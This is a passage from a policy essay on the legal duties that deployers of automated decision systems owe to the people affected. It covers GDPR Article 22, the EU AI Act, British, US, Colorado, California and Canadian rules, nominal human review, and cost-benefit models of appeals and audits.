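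In 2025 Massachusetts required insurers to submit prior authorisation data for each category of service. It published an analysis of the data in 2026, then used it to ban prior authorisation for many in-network services, including physiotherapy and radiology for cancer patients. Some of these services had attracted the most requests and had high approval rates. The state therefore learned mainly from approved requests, which never reach appeal.

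Even a perfect log contains only the cases that people appealed, so an organisation also needs to audit random samples of its refusals and approvals. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. Logs can be better at finding rare faults if the people affected complain, while audits can find common faults that nobody spots, such as notices sent to the wrong address. The auditor must check each decision against the law and the person's real circumstances, because an auditor who repeated Robodebt's averaging would have approved every debt.

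Once staff have found a faulty rule, they can use the agency's records to list everyone it affected and reopen those cases without waiting for appeals. In the example, this would reach the 920 people the appeals missed. Automatic re-examination is also risky, since Robodebt was itself a mass review of old benefit awards. An agency can reduce the risk by automating only corrections that favour the person and having staff investigate before asking anyone for money back.

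## What the law requires of deployers

An agency that finds a faulty rule can reopen every case the rule affected, but none of the main laws on automated decisions expressly requires it to. These laws mostly regulate how an organisation treats an individual. Some apply whenever software contributes to a decision, while others apply only when no human takes part, which a deployer may try to avoid by having an employee nominally approve each decision. Laws for particular industries, such as the EU's rules for online platforms and consumer loans, sometimes give people more protection than the general laws do.

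### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation in the EU, public or private, that handles personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The type of software makes no difference, so a fixed income threshold like South Africa's would count as automated processing, just as a neural network would.

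A deployer may still automate such a decision completely if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. A loan applicant's right to contest a decision therefore comes from the GDPR itself, while a benefit claimant's depends on the national law that authorises the decision.

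Deployers must also tell people that they make fully automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic. Anyone can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a human took part in the decision. A right to correction would have let DiJuana Davis remove the stranger's address from her TennCare file, if she had known it was there. When someone contests a decision, the deployer normally has a month to tell them what it has done, or up to three months in complex cases.

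National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2021 Italy's authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because riders had no procedure to get human intervention or contest its algorithms' decisions, including decisions that shut them out of work. The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024 and found that riders still lacked these safeguards.

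Even a deployer that complies can offer a weak review. Article 22 lets the deployer's own staff answer the challenge, does not specify what they must read, and does not suspend the decision during the review. Someone whose challenge fails can complain to the authority or go to court.

### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the draft moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a deployer call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Under current guidance from EU regulators, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well, so a bank whose staff could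 assess loans by hand may struggle to rely on the contract exception.

The member states kept only part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April on a compromise draft, says the draft keeps the prohibition but clarifies in the preamble that automation need not be the only way to take the decision. A second note in June left both points unchanged. Ambassadors agreed the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Article 22 stays as it was in 2018 until the two sides agree a text.

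The clarification would let more companies fully automate contract decisions, but people would keep their right to human intervention and to contest the decision. A refused applicant could be better off with a bank that openly automates its refusals than with one where a clerk approves each refusal without reading it.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits and migration. Under Article 26, these deployers must follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

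Article 86 gives anyone harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to any decision based on the system's output if the effects are serious enough, so a deployer cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision. But the article does not give the person a right to contest the decision or have it reconsidered. They can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, which can fine a deployer for breaking the Act but does not decide the person's case.

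Article 27 comes closest to requiring a complaints process. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints. The Act sets no minimum standard for those arrangements, so a deployer could describe an appeal that only reruns the software.

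These duties were due to start in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement that postponed them, and the Digital Policy Alert entry on the adopted regulation records the Council's approval on 29 June 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either. The Act also exempts systems that private deployers already have in service when the duties start, unless the design changes significantly.

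The Act will also not cover every system that makes automated decisions, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and TennCare's eligibility rules would probably have fallen outside the Act if they had been used in the EU, though GDPR Article 22 could have applied to any decision that no human checked.

### Britain's replacement for Article 22

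Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Organisations may now automate significant decisions without meeting one of the three old exceptions, provided they put safeguards in place. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

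The deployer must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also apply where a law authorises the decision, so on this point a British benefit claimant has a firmer right than the GDPR itself gives a claimant in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, enforces the safeguards. The Act sets no deadline for the human review, does not require an independent reviewer, and does not suspend the decision.

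The deployer owes none of the four safeguards under these articles if there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A guide published by Chambers and Partners advises employers that the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were applying the idea inconsistently. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful. They could specify whether an employee who approves refusals in bulk meets the requirement.

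The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would meet that test even if the officer never used the opportunity. The Act also allows police and other law enforcement bodies exemptions from the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, provided the body reconsiders the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as it reasonably can. The person affected may never learn of the original decision or its reconsideration, so the reviewer may not hear facts that would clear them.

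### Federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects, according to Mondaq. An employee's signature therefore does not exempt a system from the memo if the AI's output was still the main reason for the decision.

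An Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo requires federal agencies to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing, impact assessment, human oversight, and "consistent remedies or appeals", according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance. An agency must pause a system that does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive any practice if the agency publishes the waiver. OMB, which is itself part of the government, oversees compliance, and the memo gives individuals no right to sue.

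Under the provision on appeals, agencies should offer timely human review and a chance to appeal harmful results "when appropriate", building on the processes they already have. An agency could therefore point to an existing appeal process, even if it works badly.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the current memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy. The earlier memo also required agencies to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out where practicable. The current memo keeps the right to appeal but drops the notice and opt-out requirements, so people may not learn that AI was involved in a decision they have a right to challenge.

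The memo does not bind Medicare Advantage insurers or state agencies such as TennCare. It also excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so it probably does not cover the police-database match that ended thousands of student records in 2025.

### Colorado and California

Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, even if a person makes the final choice.

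Colorado removed the duties that applied to the system as a whole. Deployers no longer have to assess its impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) or take active steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The state kept the duties owed to individuals. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (Particle.news) lists advance notice, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review, along with three years of record-keeping.

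Colorado has reversed the pattern Kaminski and Urban criticised, in which proposals covered the system but neglected the individual. Someone refused a flat because of another tenant's debts should be able to correct the record and have a person review the decision. If the software treats a whole group unfairly, each person will have to notice and challenge their own refusal, though other discrimination laws still apply. The attorney general, who enforces the law, has to write rules by 1 January on what deployers must disclose.

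California's rules on automated decision-making technology, written by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), apply to businesses above certain sizes but not to government agencies. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, lending and health care. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Businesses will have to notify people before using the technology on them, and people can ask how it reached a result about them and opt out of it. A business can usually refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. California is therefore unusual in giving deployers an incentive to offer an appeal, though it does not require one.

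Like Britain's, the rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To use what National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is demanding, but the business initially decides for itself whether it has met it. Someone who gets no notice because the business thinks it is exempt has little chance to show that the reviewer approved the output without properly reviewing it.

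### Canada's directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems used in "making or supporting" administrative decisions, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, and its definition includes rule-based software. A department must publish an impact assessment, give notice when software will make a decision "in whole or in part", and afterwards explain how and why it was made. For systems in the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

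Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision through existing routes, but the directive does not create an appeal where the law provides none. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, oversees compliance, but departments that break the rules face no fine. The directive does not bind provinces or private companies.

### The nominal human

In the EU, Britain and California, the strongest duties on deployers apply only if no human took any real part in the decision. An employee who signs off on a computer's results without any real influence on them can still deprive the person affected of rights, without improving the decision.

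Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications a year. If the decisions are fully automated and 5% of those applicants contest them, staff who spend half an hour on each case will need 250 hours. The lender would spend less on staff if an employee instead approved every refusal at 36 seconds each, which would take 100 hours. This would help applicants less, because the lender could then argue that nobody has a right to contest.

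In 2018 guidance, European regulators warned that a deployer "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling closed a related gap by treating some credit scores as automated decisions.

Courts have found it hard to decide when human review is more than symbolic. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud, and told the Amsterdam District Court that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that the human part of the same process was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had or how much they had contributed, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. Uber still did not give two of the drivers the information that the court had ordered, and a judge later required it to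 pay €584,000 in penalties.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man who was refused a work permit complained about Chinook, a tool that arranges applicants' details so that officers can work through them quickly. Canada's Federal Court found that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision, and asked only whether the decision was reasonable. The officer's role was enough to settle the complaint about Chinook, whereas the Dutch court asked what the employees had added. The courts also applied different law, since Article 22 makes human involvement a legal test and Canadian judicial review does not.

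People affected by a decision can seldom prove that its human review was nominal, because the deployer holds the records of who opened the file and for how long. Outsiders learned how little time Cigna's doctors had spent on refusals only because ProPublica obtained internal figures. Uber lost partly because it failed to explain its process, and it might have won if the judges had expected the drivers to prove what happened in Kraków.

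Colorado's wider trigger avoids most of this argument. Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager, who could open any application, reads only the top 50. The employer might claim that the manager made the choice, but the ranking plainly had a material influence on the outcome for the other 450. Under Colorado's test, the employer would have to address what the software did rather than how diligent the manager was.

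The case for the narrower trigger is that nearly every office decision involves software. If any contribution counted, an official who used a spreadsheet to add up someone's income might have to send notices and arrange reviews, and people would soon ignore the notices. Words such as "materially" and "principal" are meant to exclude trivial uses, but courts will have to decide which uses are trivial.

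Laws that apply widely have tended to give people weak rights. The AI Act and Canada's directive cover software that only assists a human decision-maker, but neither creates a right to have the decision reconsidered. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive covers such software and creates that right for loans, and Colorado will do the same for a broader range of decisions if its law takes effect on time.

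In the table, "partly" means the duty is conditional, covers only some cases or relies on existing routes. "Internal" means review by the deployer's own staff. The rules are weakest on remedy, because none of them requires a deployer to repair the harm that a wrong decision caused while it was in effect. However, the GDPR and its British version allow people to claim compensation in court if the deployer broke data protection law.

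| Rules | What triggers them | Notice | Reasons | Evidence | Filing | Review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | No real human influence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal | Partly |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk AI makes or assists the decision | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Britain, Articles 22A–22D and related rights | No meaningful human involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal | Partly |
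| US memo M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Software materially influences the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal | No |
| California, from January 2027 | No qualifying human involvement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Canada's directive | Software makes or supports the decision | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |

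## Should deployers be required to keep a correction channel open?

The general laws on automated decisions mostly require deployers to offer some kind of review. They don't require deployers to show that their reviews correct mistakes, or bar them from automating refusals if the reviews don't. A stronger duty would cost money and could slow down decisions for people who need them quickly. The case for it depends on how much harm it would prevent, and on whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

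### Why deployers should pay

Whoever chooses a system should bear the cost of its errors, because otherwise the cheapest system can look like the best one. Suppose an agency pays $12 for an employee to decide a case and $2 for software to do it, but the software wrongly refuses one more person in every 100 than the employee would, and that person loses $2,000. The agency saves $10 a case, while applicants lose an average of $20. The agency will keep the software unless it has to correct the refusals and pay for the harm. Having to pay influences governments less than companies, since the money comes from taxpayers, often after the people responsible have left. Australia, for example, signed its second Robodebt settlement ten years after the scheme began.

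Many of the people affected also have no good alternative. A benefit claimant has only one agency to apply to. A refused borrower can try another lender, but that lender may buy the same faulty credit file. A photographer banned from Instagram can join another platform, but she leaves her followers behind. If an online shop's fraud filter rejects an order for a kettle, the customer can buy one from another shop, so requiring a correction channel would add little.

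Deployers also need to hear from the people they have wronged, as TennCare did before it changed its checks. Without a working correction channel, those people have to challenge the whole system. Pi and colleagues put the dispute over Arkansas's home care algorithm at seven years and the Dutch childcare benefits dispute at eight. The dispute over the algorithm behind Jordan's Takaful cash assistance had lasted more than seven years and was still going.

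### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The balancing test for due process comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency, relying on a questionnaire and medical reports, told him it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments ended after July. He could have asked for a reconsideration and then a hearing, but he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* had held for people on welfare.

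The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. It ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought people who lost them would usually have something else to live on. The decisions rested on medical reports, which doctors could explain in writing. The Court also expected that most people would ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until it was held.

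The dissent pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The Court's own footnotes also weaken its point about private resources. In 1965 the median disabled worker's family had an income of $2,836 a year and held $940 in cash, stocks and bonds, which is about four months' income. The wait for a final decision after a hearing was more than a year.

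The parties disagreed about the risk of error because they used different reversal rates. Eldridge's supporters cited 58.6%, the share of appealed refusals that hearings reversed, while the government's side cited 3.3%. Kubitschek, in *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989), explains that the lower figure counted everyone who had lost at reconsideration, including those who did not appeal. If both figures describe the same group, only about 5.6% of them appealed. Even if every hearing was right, between 3% and 98% of the refusals could have been wrong. The Supreme Court was right that such statistics could not settle the matter, but it had no better measure of the risk.

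Congress later gave disability recipients much of what Eldridge had asked for. A 1983 law, at first temporary, let them keep their payments until an administrative judge had ruled.

The constitutional test binds only governments, but the same three factors can guide a legal duty on any deployer. Extra procedure is worth having if the number of wrong decisions it corrects, multiplied by the harm each correction avoids, exceeds its cost.

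### A stopped benefit

Suppose an agency stops 10,000 people's benefits a year, each worth $800 a month. It considers letting people keep their payments while a reviewer looks at their case. Each review takes three months and costs $300. Of those wrongly cut off, 60% ask for a review, compared with 20% of those rightly cut off. Reviewers decide correctly, and the agency recovers a quarter of what it paid during the review to people who lose.

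| Share of stoppages that were wrong | Wrongly cut off people who keep their income | Cost to the agency | Cost per person protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | $4.15 million | $34,600 |
| 10% | 600 | $3.96 million | $6,600 |
| 40% | 2,400 | $3.24 million | $1,350 |

Each person protected keeps $2,400 that would otherwise arrive late. If 40% of stoppages are wrong, protecting that $2,400 costs less than $2,400. If 10% are wrong, it costs nearly three times that amount, and whether it is worth it depends on what a three-month gap does to people. Someone with savings will manage, but someone without them may lose a home, as Eldridge did. If 2% are wrong, the agency would do better to spend the money on quicker reviews.

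An agency therefore can't apply the test sensibly until it has audited a random sample of its stoppages. It can also reduce the cost by deciding cases faster. At a 10% error rate, taking one month instead of three would cut the unrecovered payments from $3.24 million to $1.08 million.

### A removed post

Now suppose a platform removes a million posts a month, 5% of them wrongly. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones, for a total of 24,000 appeals. At 50 cents each, reviewing them costs $12,000. If reviewers restore four in five of the wrongly removed posts that users appeal, the platform restores 4,000 posts at $3 each, which few people would call too much even for holiday photos.

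Leaving posts up during the review is harder to justify. The 19,000 appeals against correct removals would keep those posts online, and some would be scams or threats against particular people. Paying a benefit for too long costs the public money, but a threat left online harms someone who has no part in the appeal. Speed also matters more here, because a post about a Saturday protest is of little use if the platform restores it on Monday.

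An independent review might cost $100, which is too much for one holiday photo but reasonable for an account that brings in a photographer's customers. A platform's duty should therefore depend on what the user has lost.

### Cost, delay and abuse

The Supreme Court warned that the cost of protecting undeserving people may "come out of the pockets of the deserving". The $3.96 million in the benefit example would pay about 410 people for a year, but it protects 600 people for three months each, which is 150 years of income in total. If the budget is fixed, this is a serious objection to continuing everyone's payments. It is a much weaker objection to the reviews alone, which cost $720,000.

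A deployer can cut the cost of reviews further by checking each challenge briefly before giving it a full hearing. Huang and Grote argue that evidence showing a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. If a brief check costs $20 and sends 30% of challenges to a $300 review, handling 10,000 challenges would cost $1.1 million instead of $3 million. But TennCare's lawyers used such a check to close cases that deserved a hearing, so the standard for passing it has to be low, and someone should regularly recheck a sample of the rejected challenges.

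Deployers also worry that notices and appeals help fraudsters, and that software will flood them with challenges. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took a sensible approach to fraud. Federal agencies did not have to let people opt out of AI used only to detect fraud, and could delay a notice during an active investigation. But they still had to notify people when AI had led to a decision against them, such as a finding that a transaction was fraudulent. A complete exemption for fraud would have excluded the people whom MiDAS falsely accused.

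The worry about volume is also reasonable now that chatbots write appeals. Landau and colleagues called in 2024 for research into "out-of-control" contestability, though their example was bots flooding public consultations with comments. Grouping appeals about the same rule and reviewing the rule once would help more than deciding thousands of similar appeals separately.

### Reviewers who are worse than the model

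Some reviewers make more mistakes than the software they review. If a reviewer is right 85% of the time, 15% of reviewed decisions will end up wrong, so review reduces errors whenever more than 15% of the appealed decisions were wrong to begin with.

Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, and a reviewer decides 15% of cases wrongly whether or not the original refusal was correct. If people appeal at the same rate in both situations, review raises the share of wrong decisions among appealed cases from 5% to 15%. If people with wrong refusals are ten times as likely to appeal, review lowers that share from 34% to 15%. This selection effect makes reversal rates misleading, but it is useful here because it sends reviewers the cases that most need review. Sending every refusal to the same reviewer would triple the number of errors.

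Kubitschek, who had represented hundreds of disability claimants, cites congressional studies in which two adjudicators working separately agreed on a case just over a quarter of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, so the studies probably counted finer differences or looked at unusually difficult cases. Still, reviewers who disagree that much would make appeals partly a matter of luck. A deployer should have to measure its reviewers' accuracy as well as its software's.

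### Who benefits, and who hides behind the channel

Appeals mainly protect people who can write a letter, or who know someone who can. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to explain decisions, suggest what evidence would strengthen a case and guide people through an appeal. It calls this a partial remedy for unequal access to lawyers, and acknowledges that an agency might offer explanations designed to discourage appeals and that a tool giving legal advice might count as practising law without a licence. Because an agency has an interest in whether people appeal, a legal aid group or an ombudsman would be better placed to run the tool. Other safeguards, such as random audits, protect people who never appeal.

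A more serious objection is that a weak channel can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. South Africa's Treasury defended the grant's bank check partly by pointing to an appeal that repeated the same check. A list of reasons for a decision can reassure people in the same way, although Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it may reveal little about whether the decision was correct.

This is a reason to define the duty by results. A law that requires only "an appeals process" risks producing one like South Africa's. Requiring a deployer to show how many known errors its process corrects is harder to satisfy on paper alone. Landau and colleagues similarly recommended that agencies test their contestability features on real examples before launch, without leaving anyone in the test worse off than under the old system.

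### Would the money do more good if it prevented errors?

Preventing errors often looks like better value than correcting them. Suppose $1 million could fund either better data that would prevent 500 of 1,000 wrong stoppages, or appeals that would correct 600 of them. The appeals would help more people, but only after a three-month interruption.

But the agency first has to find out what causes the errors, and it learns much of that from appeals and audits. Some tools combine prevention and correction. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that queries a hiring system twice for each decision, to find rejections that would have gone the other way if signals of a protected trait had not lowered the score. It can send these to a person before the rejection becomes final, so the applicant doesn't have to notice the problem. It can also produce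 a ranked list for the bias audits that New York City requires.

This kind of check finds only the fault it was designed to find. It would miss a rejection caused by the software misreading an applicant's employment dates. Nobody can write a check for every possible fault in advance, so prevention reduces the need for a correction channel without removing it.

### Comparing the designs

The table applies seven designs to the agency that stops 10,000 people's benefits, 1,000 of them wrongly. As before, 600 of those 1,000 people ask for a review, along with 1,800 whom the agency rightly cut off. But the agency's own reviewers now correct only 500 of the 600 mistakes, and an independent reviewer would correct the other 100.

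| Design | Yearly cost in the example | Failure it would cure | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review on request | $720,000 | No review at all | 100 wrong reviews, and 400 people who never ask |
| Automatic independent review of refused appeals, at $500 each | $950,000 | Biased or careless internal review | The same 400 people |
| Suspensive effect for three months | $3.24 million in unrecovered payments | A remedy that comes too late | People who miss the deadline |
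| Win by default, if the agency cannot produce 5% of files | $864,000 in a year's benefits to 90 ineligible people | Withheld or missing evidence | Wrong decisions with complete files |
| Random audit of 300 unappealed stoppages | $90,000 | Lost notices and challenges nobody filed | Rare faults |
| Compensation of $500 per corrected mistake | $300,000 | Harm suffered during the wait | People who never learn of the mistake |
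| Bar on automated stoppages, with staff deciding each case for $100 | $1 million | A channel that fails at several steps | Human mistakes |

The audit is by far the cheapest option. Of the 7,600 people who did not ask for a review, 400 were wrongly cut off, so auditing a sample of 300 should uncover about 16 of these errors, perhaps enough to reveal a shared cause.

The independent reviews cost $9,500 for each extra correction, which is poor value if corrections are their only benefit. But in Medicare Advantage, the prospect of outside review may also make insurers reconsider their denials more carefully.

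Letting a person win by default when the deployer cannot produce its files does not hurt a deployer that keeps them, but the win has to be binding, as Europe's content disputes show. Keeping files is becoming more important for agencies that use AI. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises American agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record, although relying on its output in a decision may do so. Graham (2026) reported the guidance in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next one. If an official destroyed an AI summary of a claimant's file after writing the decision, a reviewer could not check whether the summary had left something out. Under a default rule,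 the agency would bear the risk of deleting the summary.

Compensation could, like a fine for each reversal, lead internal reviewers to reverse fewer decisions. The payment should therefore be highest when an auditor or independent reviewer finds a mistake after the deployer has defended the decision.

A ban on automated refusals needs a clear trigger. Regulators could suspend automated refusals if reviewers corrected fewer than, say, 80% of a set of known mistakes, and let them resume once the reviewers passed the test.

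None of these designs guarantees that the deployer will fix the rule behind a mistake. Kubitschek describes a policy called nonacquiescence, under which the Social Security Administration obeyed an appeals court's ruling for the person who won the case but kept applying its own rule to others. Abiri wants remedies to change such rules, and would also require published timelines and give reviewers access to what they need.

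### What became of the 2024 recommendations

Landau and colleagues published 17 recommendations for American government systems on 1 March 2024. Four weeks later, the Biden administration's memo to federal agencies set several similar requirements, but Friedler and Selbst say these came mainly from the administration's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

| What Landau and colleagues recommended | Where it stands for federal agencies |
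|---|---|
| Tell people when automation helped to decide their case | Required in 2024 for adverse decisions, dropped in 2025 |
| Consider not automating, and keep a way to withdraw the system | Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that breaks the rules |
| Monitor the number and kind of challenges | Not among the minimum practices |
| Test the contestability features before launch | Agencies must test the AI, but need not test the appeal |
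| Keep records that allow a decision to be reproduced | Traceability "where possible" |
| Let people present legally relevant facts that the software ignores | Not among the minimum practices |
| Write contestability into contracts | Contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI |
| Apply the same standards to states and to private scoring companies | Not adopted in the memos |

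The other recommendations are to involve affected people and a range of experts, make appeals equally accessible, train staff, share knowledge, do further research, and start with low-risk systems. The current memo covers some of this by requiring agencies to let the public give feedback "where appropriate" and to avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people who appeal. It dropped a useful fallback from the Biden-era memo, which told agencies that could not offer an appeal to create some other form of human oversight.

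What remains of the requirement depends on which systems count as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a federal benefit, or for removing protected speech. Its list also includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category. The two positions are consistent if a person makes the choice and the AI's output is not a principal basis for it.

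### Deployer, developer or state?

The deployer should owe the duty to the affected person because it chose the system, holds the file and can change the decision. The person often does not know who wrote the software and should not have to find out.

However, the deployer may depend on the developer for the evidence. If a supplier updates its model every month and keeps no old versions, an agency cannot reproduce a decision from last spring. Landau and colleagues recommend that government contracts require contestability as a core feature, and that contractors be barred from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. A large agency can insist on such terms, but a landlord with ten flats who buys tenant screening cannot, so the law would have to impose them on developers directly. If a fault in the product caused the error, the deployer should be able to recover the cost from the developer.

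The state should provide what deployers cannot credibly provide themselves, including independent reviewers, audits and help for people who appeal. Small deployers could share an outside dispute body and pay for each case, as platforms do in Europe. If the state is the deployer, the reviewers and auditors need to be independent of the agency that made the decision.

The size of the duty should depend on how much a person stands to lose and whether a later correction can restore it. Canada's directive already partly accounts for both. It bases a system's impact level on a questionnaire score, and the questionnaire covers how reversible the decision is. But departments can lower their score by describing precautions they have taken, and as Friedler and Selbst observe, scoring encourages trade-offs between different risks. So a department could in principle offset an irreversible harm with good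 documentation.

It would be safer to treat reversibility as a separate test. For a removed holiday photo, a quick human review on request and an occasional audit are enough. A refused loan is more serious, so the lender should also have to consider new evidence and correct the record it relied on. If a wrong decision would make someone lose their home, medical treatment or right to stay in a country, the deployer should not carry it out until a person with the power to change it has heard their side. A deployer that cannot provide these hearings can still automate its approvals and leave the refusals to staff, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs does with survivors' claims.
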